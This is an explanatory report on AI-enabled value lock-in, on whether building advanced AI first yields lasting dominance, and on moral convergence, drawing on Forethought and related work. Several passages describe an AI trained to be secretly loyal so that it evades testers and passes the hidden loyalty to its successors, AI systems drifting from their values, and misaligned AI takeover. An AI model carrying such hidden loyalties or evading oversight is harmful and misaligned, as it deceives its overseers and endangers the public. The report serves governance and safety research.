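A single disaster, such as a meteor strike, could destroy every copy of the values in a building, so the developer would keep copies in many places. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Ord has put the existential risk from natural disasters at around 1 in 10,000 per century. A civilisation that faced this risk every century would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI systems to survive such disasters much better than people would. Asteroids and supervolcanoes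 mainly threaten us by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and biological diseases wouldn't affect them. They would have to leave Earth before the ageing sun made it uninhabitable, but each expedition could carry the same stored values.

Formation Research agrees that digital minds could preserve values without error, and has proposed ways to make them less stable. One is to add random noise to an AI system's parameters while it runs, which would also make it perform worse. Another is to restart the system regularly. A restart might give other people a chance to take power, but it would also return the system to its earlier goals, which a controller who wanted those goals to last would do deliberately.

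### Keeping the same values while learning

Storing values exactly prevents accidental damage, but a mind that does anything useful has to learn, and learning can change what it wants. People's values change when they go hungry, grow old, face social pressure or hear a new argument. An AI system's values might be more separate from the rest of its thinking than a person's are, but nobody knows. If they consist of many habits and intuitions, as people's values seem to, new experience could shift them.

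Even a system that stays perfectly loyal has to decide what its instructions mean in a world that has changed. The religious developer wants everyone to rest one day in seven. Suppose his followers settle a planet where the sun takes months to cross the sky. Two equally loyal AI systems might disagree about what counts as a day there.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could deal with such cases by going back to the original:

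1. It keeps a copy of the original mind that has learned nothing since the beginning.
2. When a hard or important question comes up, it starts several fresh copies of that mind.
3. It tells each copy the relevant facts in a different order, and lets the copies argue about which summary of the facts is fair.
4. The copies discuss the question and decide.
5. The AI systems that do the everyday work follow the decision.

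Taking a majority vote among several copies removes most differences that arise by chance. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong answer because of how the facts were presented to it. If these mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 copies will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if some fact or argument changes every copy's mind in the same way, the vote will be unanimous and won't protect the original values.

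The institution then has to decide whether its values have drifted or whether the copies have learned something. One test is to give a less-informed copy a fair summary of what the better-informed copies now want. If it is confident that they have broken a rule it never wanted broken, that is a sign of drift. Another sign is that the copies' decision depends on the order in which they heard the arguments, even though they think the order shouldn't matter. An institution afraid of drift could choose a safe but imperfect option, and build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep others from hearing it.

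An institution could also forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new questions came up. A creed could then last even if anyone who thought it through would find it incoherent.

The AI systems that do everyday work would need checking too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest often resetting them to a version that the institution has tested thoroughly. An AI researcher couldn't be reset every day, because it needs to remember its work, so copies that have spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each of its designs. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. With thousands of digital copies of a person, for example, testers could question some under stress and others while relaxed, and monitor their brain activity for signs of lying. The paper acknowledges that this might be a terrible way to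 treat AI systems if they can suffer, but a controller who didn't care about that could do it anyway.

The paper also concedes that all "philosophically ambitious" institutions might eventually behave in much the same way if there are moral facts, or if beings across the universe have reasons to cooperate by acting alike. In that case, only an institution that refused to pursue some philosophical questions could keep whatever values it liked. So the technical case for lock-in is strongest for a controller who forbids inquiry. If the libertarian developer lets people and AI systems think about anything, while the religious developer bans the study of rival faiths, the religious developer's values may last longer simply because nobody examines them.

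### Keeping everyone else from interfering

The developer's institution would also have to withstand opposition from other people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, then ask whether anyone could end that dominance. Since loyal AI systems would do every essential job, a strike or a mutiny would achieve nothing. Opponents would have to cause active harm, which the institution could watch for.

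In 2022, renting computing power probably equal to a human brain's or greater cost about $10 an hour. Using that much to watch each of the world's 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computation has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At the faster rate, the yearly bill would be about $2 trillion after one decade. At the slower rate, it would be about $19 trillion after two. Advanced AI might also make the world much richer, and so better able to pay.

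According to the paper, a dominant institution probably wouldn't need to watch everybody so closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it and from leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. It might also have to suppress certain ideas if hearing them could corrupt its AI systems, though the paper rates this as unlikely. The institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the rules by voting, if its founder wanted that. The main uncertainty about weapons concerns computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many.

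Aliens are an exception, since they might be stronger than the institution when they first meet it. According to the models the paper relies on, that meeting is probably billions of years away. A lock-in that lasted until then would still shape an enormous amount of the future.

### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about storing information and suppressing rivals solid, but they are less certain about aligning AI and preventing drift. They expect that if people can't align AI at all, misaligned AI systems will rule, rather than human politics carrying on as before. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a civilisation could stay stable for a trillion years, and say that this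 deserves a probability of at least 20%.

The alignment problem in this argument is also easier than the one developers face today. The institution's AI systems need only be about as capable as people, and they don't have to compete with unaligned AI, because the institution can ban it. But this only helps a controller who is already dominant, because a developer still in the race doesn't have time for slow and careful methods.

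These claims are about what someone could do, but the paper also gives reasons why people might choose stability. A libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. People with very different values might all want to prevent anyone from ever using a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Rich societies could spend a lot on stability without making anyone poorer.

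A less obvious reason is self-preservation. AI systems think much faster than people, so wars, inventions and shifts of power might come faster too. Rulers who wanted only to survive and stay in power for the rest of their lives might have to make society far more stable than it is now. Once they had built a way to enforce treaties and inspect AI systems, making that stability last a few orders of magnitude longer might take little more effort. They wouldn't need to know at the start what they wanted to preserve. A group could begin by keeping the peace, then grow more certain of its opinions and less willing to change them over the next few hundred years.

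### MacAskill's further mechanisms

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill accepts this argument and adds other ways early choices could last, some of which don't need a hegemon. A single country could have an AI enforce its constitution, and the arrangement would last as long as the country kept its share of world power. Two countries could bind each other in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI systems would obey a treaty.

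Immortality would let the same people stay in charge indefinitely. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI that closely imitated him. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin. Immortality would also give rulers a selfish reason to care about the distant future, since they would live to enjoy it.

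Controllers could also design their successors. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a permanent dictatorship would more likely approve of it sincerely than secretly hate it, as most people imagine, because the regime would have created them to approve. It would then have no need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if parents chose their children's moral views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality also advances this way, a generation that designs the next one to agree with it could end moral progress by accident.

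People might redesign themselves too. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A party loyalist could do the same to prove his loyalty, and in some communities others might feel strong pressure to follow. Some changes would last because people would want to keep them. A person who wants to obey a teacher, and also wants to go on wanting this, has no reason to reverse the change.

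MacAskill's remaining mechanisms reduce outside disruption. At technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything they can, no new invention will upset the order. Better forecasting would make rulers less likely to lose power through a mistake. A hegemon would have no rivals to push it to change, and a dictator might never hear an argument against his views. MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so the values they preserved might be especially bad.

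Finally, defence-dominance would mean that holding territory took far fewer resources than seizing it. If this were true of star systems, whoever first owned them could keep them indefinitely, so the method of allocating them would have permanent effects. If stars went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful at the start of space settlement would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. The decision could come soon after advanced AI, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but the initial allocation would still strongly influence the final one.

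### Lock-in escape velocity

A controller doesn't need any of this technology on the first day. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably keep power for ten years. During that time they make it very likely that they will last another 20, and during those 20 they secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

The switching model introduced at the start of this report shows when the method works. There, each of two regimes has some chance of giving way to the other in every period, and the effect of the race shrinks accordingly. If the chances change over time, the share of the initial difference that remains after n periods is

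(1 − p₁ − q₁) × (1 − p₂ − q₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ − qₙ)

where p and q are the two switching probabilities in each period. The table assumes that they are equal, since either winner could use the same methods to hold on to power.

| Each regime's switching probability | Left after 10 periods | Left after a million periods | Left forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 11% | Effectively none | None |
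| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 54% | 5% | None |
| Starts at 10% and halves every period | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Starts at 30% and halves every period | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, the danger keeps falling, but the difference still disappears eventually. For some of the difference to last, the danger has to fall fast enough that the switching probabilities, added up over an endless future, come to a finite total. In the third row it does, and the controller faces most of the danger in the first three periods. After those periods 68% of the difference remains, and 65% remains forever.

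The periods in MacAskill's example also get longer, which makes the difference fade far more slowly but doesn't make it permanent. Suppose each regime has a 5% chance of losing power in every period, however long the period lasts. If the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, more than a million years have passed after 17 periods, and 17% of the difference is left. After a billion years, 6% is left. For the difference to last forever, the chance of losing power has to fall from each period to the next.

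If early entrenchment can grow in this way, the point of no return might come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill's example is the American Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States won the race and built AI systems to enforce institutions based on those values, the Founding Fathers would have influenced the very long-run future without planning to.

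MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. For example, if two rivals are equally likely to become the hegemon, the future might be worth 43 on average under one and 57 under the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in either case. Before anyone knows the winner, the variance is 10² + 7², or 149. Afterwards it is 100, about a third lower.

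Much would still be unsettled. If the outcomes in this example are normally distributed, the future under the worse hegemon has about a 16% chance of being better than the future under the other. MacAskill's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he says he isn't confident that the events it is based on will happen.

### Takeover and evolution

Hanson raised the best-known objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, when *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022. He argued that MacAskill was using "value lock-in" to describe two very different processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the second, values stop changing because rivals in a stable universe have competed for so long that the fittest values have become the most common.

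The winner's values would last after a takeover but might not survive a long competition, so a prediction that values will lock in isn't enough to show whether the first controller matters.

MacAskill's later essay largely avoids the confusion, because it lists competition as a cause of change and says that hegemony or defence-dominance could end competition. But its definition of lock-in, taken from Finnveden and his co-authors, still covers both processes, since either would greatly reduce the range of likely outcomes.

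Hanson also denied that immortality makes values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, yet it "rots" and its behaviour changes. He added that it is easy to imagine immortals competing, since biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely.

The reply is that firms and software differ from the proposed institution in ways that matter. A firm changes partly because new people replace the old ones, and its dead founder cannot be brought back to explain what he intended. Software usually rots because programmers alter it, or because the systems around it change while it stays the same. Even a perfectly preserved copy could stop working well in a new environment, which is why the institution needs both unchanging judges and workers that learn. Hanson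 is right that immortality alone is not enough, but the argument for lock-in also relies on exact copying, loyal workers and the absence of strong rivals. He doubted that any one power would get far enough ahead to have no strong rivals, and if he is right, the case for lock-in by a single winner is much weaker.

Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a recorded talk from a non-profit that promotes advanced technology, argues that people often use "values" to mean shifting symbols that help a faction coordinate, rather than their deepest motives. People have always got hungry and wanted shelter, while laws and mission statements have changed a great deal. So it matters whether a controller preserves his motives or only the symbols. If he keeps the same slogans but his AI systems reinterpret them every century, his values haven't lasted in any useful sense.

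In his book, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend centuries debating what is good before doing anything irreversible, and rules to stop one culture from crowding out the others. Hanson also worried that any body strong enough to enforce this could itself impose one set of values. MacAskill acknowledged the paradox that preventing a thorough lock-in may require locking in some institutions.

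A world government might also decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that more global governance may make the whole world system more likely to rot, because some kinds of systems decay while others keep innovating. Restoring AI officials to their original state would keep them loyal, but it might not remove thousands of years of accumulated rules and bad investments. The controller's institutions could then fail even if the controller's values never changed. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admitted that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. Such a government would be more dangerous because of the same excellent management that prevented its decay.

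### Self-modification and learning

The power to redesign minds might make values less stable. People who can change their own preferences may try thousands of new ones, as they already try new music and new places to live. Immortal people may get bored. People who keep adapting through self-modification may also outcompete and eventually replace those who freeze their beliefs, in a process like evolution but much faster.

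This seems right as long as the competition continues. If one power dominates, or if defence is much easier than attack, people who adapt better may be unable to take anything from people who don't. A controller can also keep his goals fixed while changing everything else, including his skills and methods, so fixed goals needn't make him a slow competitor.

Freezing can also be permanent, whereas experimenting usually isn't. If 1% of the people still experimenting freeze their values each century, half will have done so after about 6,900 years, and nearly all within 50,000. But by then their values may be nothing like those they began with, so self-modification could produce lasting values that are not the first controller's. To preserve his own, he would have to freeze them before he started experimenting, or stop other people from experimenting at all.

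AI systems' values could drift without anyone intending it. Westover and Khandelwal helped to write a scenario for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about a system called Agent-0, whose long-term memory lets it study new research topics for months but also changes its behaviour. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices a change it can't explain, for example in its attitude to democracy. At first the changes are obvious, and the developers retrain the system whenever one appears.

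Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would guard against drift by resetting Agent-0 or having less-experienced copies supervise it. This would probably catch most drift, but the institution would lose some of what Agent-0 had learned. Suppose that each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting before its next reset, and that supervisors miss one case in 1,000. About 1,000 of a billion systems would then drift undetected, far too few to change the institution if they drifted in different directions. The danger is anything that changes many systems in the same way, such as a persuasive argument or a flaw in the supervisors themselves. Rivals that let their systems learn without interruption would also have an advantage, which is another reason why these precautions suit a controller who is already dominant.

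### Controllers who don't want permanence

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that a controller might be able to make his values permanent but decide not to. Many people who have held power have accepted limits on it. The American Constitution, which MacAskill gives as an example of entrenchment, includes an amendment procedure that Americans have used 27 times.

MacAskill answers that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people. Rulers with almost any goal have reason to keep power, because power makes the goal easier to achieve. They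 may also think it reckless to leave the future open, since liberals and fascists, for example, each fear that the other will take over.

These examples show that rulers often want to destroy their opponents and stay in power, which isn't quite the same as wanting their current opinions to bind everyone for a million years. But escape velocity makes the difference less important, because a ruler who never thinks about the distant future could still extend his power by another decade each time the last extension was about to run out.

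A controller could also make a process permanent instead of an outcome. He might build an institution that only a vote could change, or one that protected people's freedom to argue and let them settle everything else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this could be good, though it would use many of the same techniques as a permanent dictatorship. The libertarian developer might prefer it, while the religious developer might see letting voters abandon God as a betrayal. Their values could then have very different chances of lasting, even if both had the same technology.

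If the first controller doesn't make its values permanent, a later one may. If each controller in turn has a 10% chance of wanting permanence and achieving it, there is an 88% chance that one of the first 20 will do so, but only a 10% chance that it will be the first.

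## Does building advanced AI first give lasting control?

Most methods for making values last suit a controller who is already dominant, and building advanced AI first doesn't guarantee dominance. The religious developer could finish first and be overtaken by the libertarian a few months later. Even if he stayed ahead, his better AI might give him no control over other people's armies and factories. His own government could also take the AI from him.

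The lock-in argument usually assumes that the first builder of advanced AI gains what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage big enough to let it dominate the world completely.

### How a small lead could become decisive

In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill argues that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would make capability grow faster than exponentially. Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, but with faster-than-exponential growth, a country's growth rate rises as it gets bigger, so the bigger country pulls away. MacAskill therefore expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group does.

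Tom Davidson works this out for whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once machines can do all work, a country can spend its output on more machine workers, which produce more output, which buys more workers. He illustrates the result with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, k sets the pace and t is time in years. Suppose the leader starts at 100, its rival starts at 80, and the leader grows by 5% a year at first. After 10 years the leader produces 200 and the rival 133. After 19 years it is 2,000 against 333. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it must stop applying before then.

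The rival in this example follows the same path as the leader, always five years behind. The gap widens because output grows more in each five-year period. If the leader is L months ahead and output doubles every D months, the leader produces 2^(L ÷ D) times as much as the rival. The table shows this ratio for a four-month lead, assuming that the rival neither trades with the leader nor copies it.

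| Time for output to double | Leader's output compared with a rival four months behind |
|---|---|
| 35 years (2% growth a year) | 0.7% more |
| 2.6 years (30% growth a year) | 9% more |
| 4 months | 2 times as much |
| 1 month | 16 times as much |
| 1 week | Over 100,000 times as much |

The first row is roughly what rich countries are used to, since output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. A report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving finds it plausible that advanced AI could push world growth above 30% a year. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology possible might double output within weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If those economists are right, a lead of a few months is worth very little.

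### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

The first obstacle for the leader is trade among other countries. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all the other countries traded freely with one another and had the same technology, they would form a bloc three times as big and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

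Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Eight times the current American share of 25% would exceed 100%, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

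No country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But the leader's share of world output would stay the same, and if output doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

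He finds copying a much stronger objection, because others can imitate technology that the leader had to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, just publishing a graph of its results made similar systems much easier to build. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell advice to manufacturers in countries such as Germany. The new robots would then be built there.

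To prevent this, a government would have to forbid sales that would make its own country richer. American policy currently favours such sales, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) sets out a plan for American dominance in AI that relies partly on technology exports. It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. But Britain, which industrialised first, had lost its lead to the United States by about 1900, while the industrial countries as a group stayed ahead for far longer.

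Copying the leader might become harder once AI systems do the research. Few people would know the important secrets, so rivals would have few people to bribe or hire away. The leader could also keep its best systems for its own use and sell weaker ones. But rivals could still buy its products, such as robots, and take them apart to learn how they work.

Another objection is that ganging up sets a bad precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this might prefer not to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

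He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that tightens its existing controls on exports of AI chips to authoritarian countries. He deliberately leaves out war, though a country that saw itself falling permanently behind would have a strong motive to attack or sabotage the leader while it still could.

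A leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Suppose the leader has 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of technology, the others catch up and its share of output falls. But if it has already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, it keeps that energy after they catch up. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of the energy.

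A single company would find all this harder. Davidson supposes that one gains a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled once a year, which is closer to what Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would be under $2 trillion after nine months, and the monopoly would have to last almost nine years for the company to overtake the rest of the world. He later added that a company's capital might double faster if its AI had first improved itself a great deal. The company would also have to persuade its government not to intervene.

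### How long have leads lasted so far?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. No model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, and some differences are within the margin of error, so a stricter count would give somewhat longer leads.

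The leading model changed every few weeks between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026, but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. By the dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the leading developer changed only nine times in that period. OpenAI led for about 94% of the time from September 2024 until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it. All the leading developers were American, counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google.

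A company's lead can disappear quickly even when it looks large. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored 5.8 points higher than the best model from any other developer. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress. An Anthropic model overtook it 47 days later, though by less than a point.

The gap between countries is also short in calendar time. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored slightly below the best model that OpenAI had released in March. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by a similar amount. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. On a stricter test, the 2026 gap was six months. The gap is wider in cyber skills, which would be especially useful for seizing power.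 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026.

These figures may understate the leaders' advantage. Companies sometimes withhold their best models from release, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A builder planning to dominate the world would also have good reason not to publish its progress.

The record gives a rough idea of how fast the decisive period would have to be for the first company to stay ahead through it. Nine changes of leading company in 1,183 days is about one every 131 days. If changes kept coming at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be

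1 − e^(−t ÷ 131)

over t days. That is about 21% in a month, 50% in three months and 94% in a year. The rate might not hold. Rivals could release models faster as AI speeds up their work too, or the leader's AI could improve so quickly that nobody caught up.

### Is AI research by AI self-sustaining yet?

A leader would be much harder to catch if its AI could keep accelerating its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this is already happening. They ask whether AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power. In their simplest version, this happens if

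r × p × c > 1

Here r is how fast AI training methods improve relative to how fast research effort grows. The factor p is how much one extra point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research. The factor c is how many points the index gains when better training methods cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of about 2.7.

They set c at about 6.5, and they set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the product to exceed 1, p must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work that p has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so progress would slow down if people stopped adding researchers and chips. But p has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

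That conclusion depends heavily on numbers that outsiders can barely measure. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency, including all parts of development, has improved tenfold a year. With that estimate in the formula and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, so today's 9% would be enough. If efficiency tripled while effort grew fivefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Effort may well be growing faster now, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

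Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The first company to do this would progress faster for a while, but rivals could catch up by making the same improvement later. AI might also become superb at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change works, without becoming equally good at running factories or fighting wars. The leader would then be far ahead in AI research without having a comparable advantage in taking over the world.

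A brief spurt could still be enough if the company used it to gain a lasting advantage. Davidson suggests that the company might use its better algorithms to attract investment and buy up most of the world's AI chips, or that it might lobby for rules that handicap its rivals.

### Builders and controllers

The builder of advanced AI will probably be a company, and companies don't have a single set of values. The company's chief executive, its board or a few engineers with access to the system could control the AI. So could a government that takes over the company, a coalition of governments that jointly supervises it, or a thief who copies the model. If a libertarian developer builds advanced AI first and a religious government then seizes his laboratory, his values will matter only if they are already in the AI and the government can't remove them.

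Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have written a report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Ordinary coups are difficult because they need many people to cooperate. If a plot needs n people and each has an independent chance r of refusing or exposing it, the chance that everyone goes along is

(1 − r)^n

If each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of getting all of them to take part. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%.

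A head of state could seize power by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. He might not have to break any rules until the replacement was complete. Someone with no official power could also do it if he were one of very few people with access to an AI far better than everyone else's. He could have thousands of copies of it plan the takeover, break into computer systems and design weapons, while his opponents relied on weaker systems or on people.

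Someone who helps to train an AI could make it secretly loyal to himself. The AI would do its job normally until it had a chance to help him take power. Testers might never find the loyalty, because they would have to guess which situation triggers it. If an army bought the AI to run its drones, the AI would still be loyal to him. An AI that helped to train its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, so he might not need to keep his job at the company. The general or president officially in charge would not know that someone else controlled the AI.

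Coups also affect whether a country can turn its lead into dominance. According to Davidson, the main obstacle is that a free country's companies will want to sell their technology abroad. A small group that had seized power, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy, could forbid these sales. A democracy that led in AI might therefore dominate the world only if it stopped being a democracy first. The main exception is an alliance of democracies that tried to outgrow its authoritarian rivals, but its members would have to accept trade restrictions for the sake of a long-term advantage.

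### When the builder is a good guide to the controller

The first builder is likely to end up in control if progress is so fast that a few months' lead gives a large advantage, if rivals can't copy the technology, and if nobody else can take the system away. The last two conditions can conflict. Restricting the best AI to a handful of trusted people makes it harder for rivals to steal, but also makes it easier for one of those people to misuse it. Sharing it among several companies, agencies and courts guards against a coup but gives rivals more chances to copy it.

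The country that builds advanced AI first is a better guide to who will control it than the company that does. On the evidence so far, the leading company could easily change during a race that lasts a year, and its government could overrule it at any point. The leading country is less likely to change, because the companies that keep overtaking one another are American. But even if we knew that an American company would be first, we wouldn't know whether the controller would be an elected government, a president no longer constrained by the courts, or a chief executive whose AI is secretly loyal to them. Those controllers might want very different futures, and they could differ from one another more than the American and Chinese governments do today.

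If progress is slow or copying is easy, the first builder may end up as one of several powers, none of them dominant. It could still preserve its values within its own territory, especially if defence were much easier than attack, but so could everyone who built advanced AI later.

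## When does the choice of leader matter, and can we tell which choice is better?

Suppose you could decide whether leader A or leader B, which might be companies or countries, builds advanced AI first, and you cared only about the very long run. The leaders' values would matter if the winner kept control, if A and B still wanted different things after reflection, and if one of them would produce a better world than the other. Their caution would matter as well, because a careless winner is more likely to lose control to its own AI systems. One formula covers both:

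V(A) − V(B) = L × N × D + C × F

L is the chance that the winner gains lasting control, and N is the chance that the two leaders' values would then fail to converge. D is how much better the future would be under A's values than under B's, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. C is how much lower the risk of a misaligned takeover would be if A won instead of B, and F is how much value a takeover would destroy. The values effect is L × N × D, and the caution effect is C × F.

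We can compare the values effect and the caution effect using invented numbers. If L is 0.3, N is 0.7 and D is 0.2, the values effect is 0.042. If A would also cut the takeover risk by two percentage points, and a takeover would destroy a future worth 0.5, the caution effect is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Chance of lasting control | Chance of convergence | Values effect | Caution effect |
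|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.126 | 0.01 |

With a 30% chance of lasting control, the leader's values and caution matter equally when convergence is about 83% likely. Above that, caution matters more. If A had better values and B were more careful, someone who thought convergence unlikely should choose A, and someone who thought it 95% likely should choose B. Caution also matters more in the third row, where the leaders' values stay different but early leads in AI rarely last.

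The formula leaves out the fact that the winner's values matter only if no takeover happens. Including this would cut the values effect from 0.042 to 0.038 at a 10% takeover risk. The formula also treats a takeover as equally bad whether or not people's values converge, which is a much bigger assumption.

### Who would converge with whom?

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three scenarios in their Forethought essay on convergence. In each, "converging" means reaching the correct moral view under good conditions and wanting to act on it.

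| Scenario | Values effect | Caution effect |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody converges | Possibly large | Depends on how AI rulers' values compare with human ones |
| Humans mostly converge with one another, but aliens and AIs mostly don't | Near zero | Full size |
| A fairly high share of humans, aliens and AIs converge | Near zero | Smaller, because AI rulers might reach the same values |

The example in which caution matters more than values fits the human-only scenario best. But MacAskill and Moorhouse find that scenario less plausible than the other two, because whatever could lead all humans to the same narrow target would probably lead AIs there too.

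If AIs do converge, a takeover would lose less of the future's value. If the future would be worth 0.5 under people and 0.4 under AI systems that had seized power, cutting the takeover risk by two percentage points adds only 0.002. Caution would still matter, because a takeover might kill people and an AI that seized power might never reflect on its values. But someone who thinks that all minds converge can't also assume that a takeover would destroy nearly everything of value.

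MacAskill and Moorhouse mention narrower versions of the human-only scenario, in which only the people of one nation, one religion or one moral outlook converge. Anyone who thinks their own country must win for the sake of the very long run, because of its people's values, seems to hold the national version. This version is harder to defend than the human one, because citizens of one country disagree about most moral questions, and it is hard to think of an argument that would persuade all of them after long reflection but not persuade foreigners.

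Convergence also requires good conditions, and leaders can differ in whether they would provide them. Suppose A has an 80% chance of leaving enough time and freedom for reflection to work, and B has a 40% chance. Suppose also that a future guided by the correct view is worth 0.9 and a future without it is worth 0.3. A's future is then worth 0.24 more on average if the winner keeps control, or 0.072 more if lasting control is only 30% likely. That is larger than the 0.042 in the original example, although the leaders' present values don't affect it. If convergence is possible but not automatic, we may learn more from a leader's willingness to let people think than from the leader's current beliefs.

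### Should people act as if everyone converges?

If almost nobody's values converge, a future that someone else controls may be worth very little by your standards, so you might decide to seek power yourself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against this with a calculation. If someone with a billionth of the world's power increased it a hundredfold, they would gain only about one part in a million of what the future would be worth to them if they held all the power.

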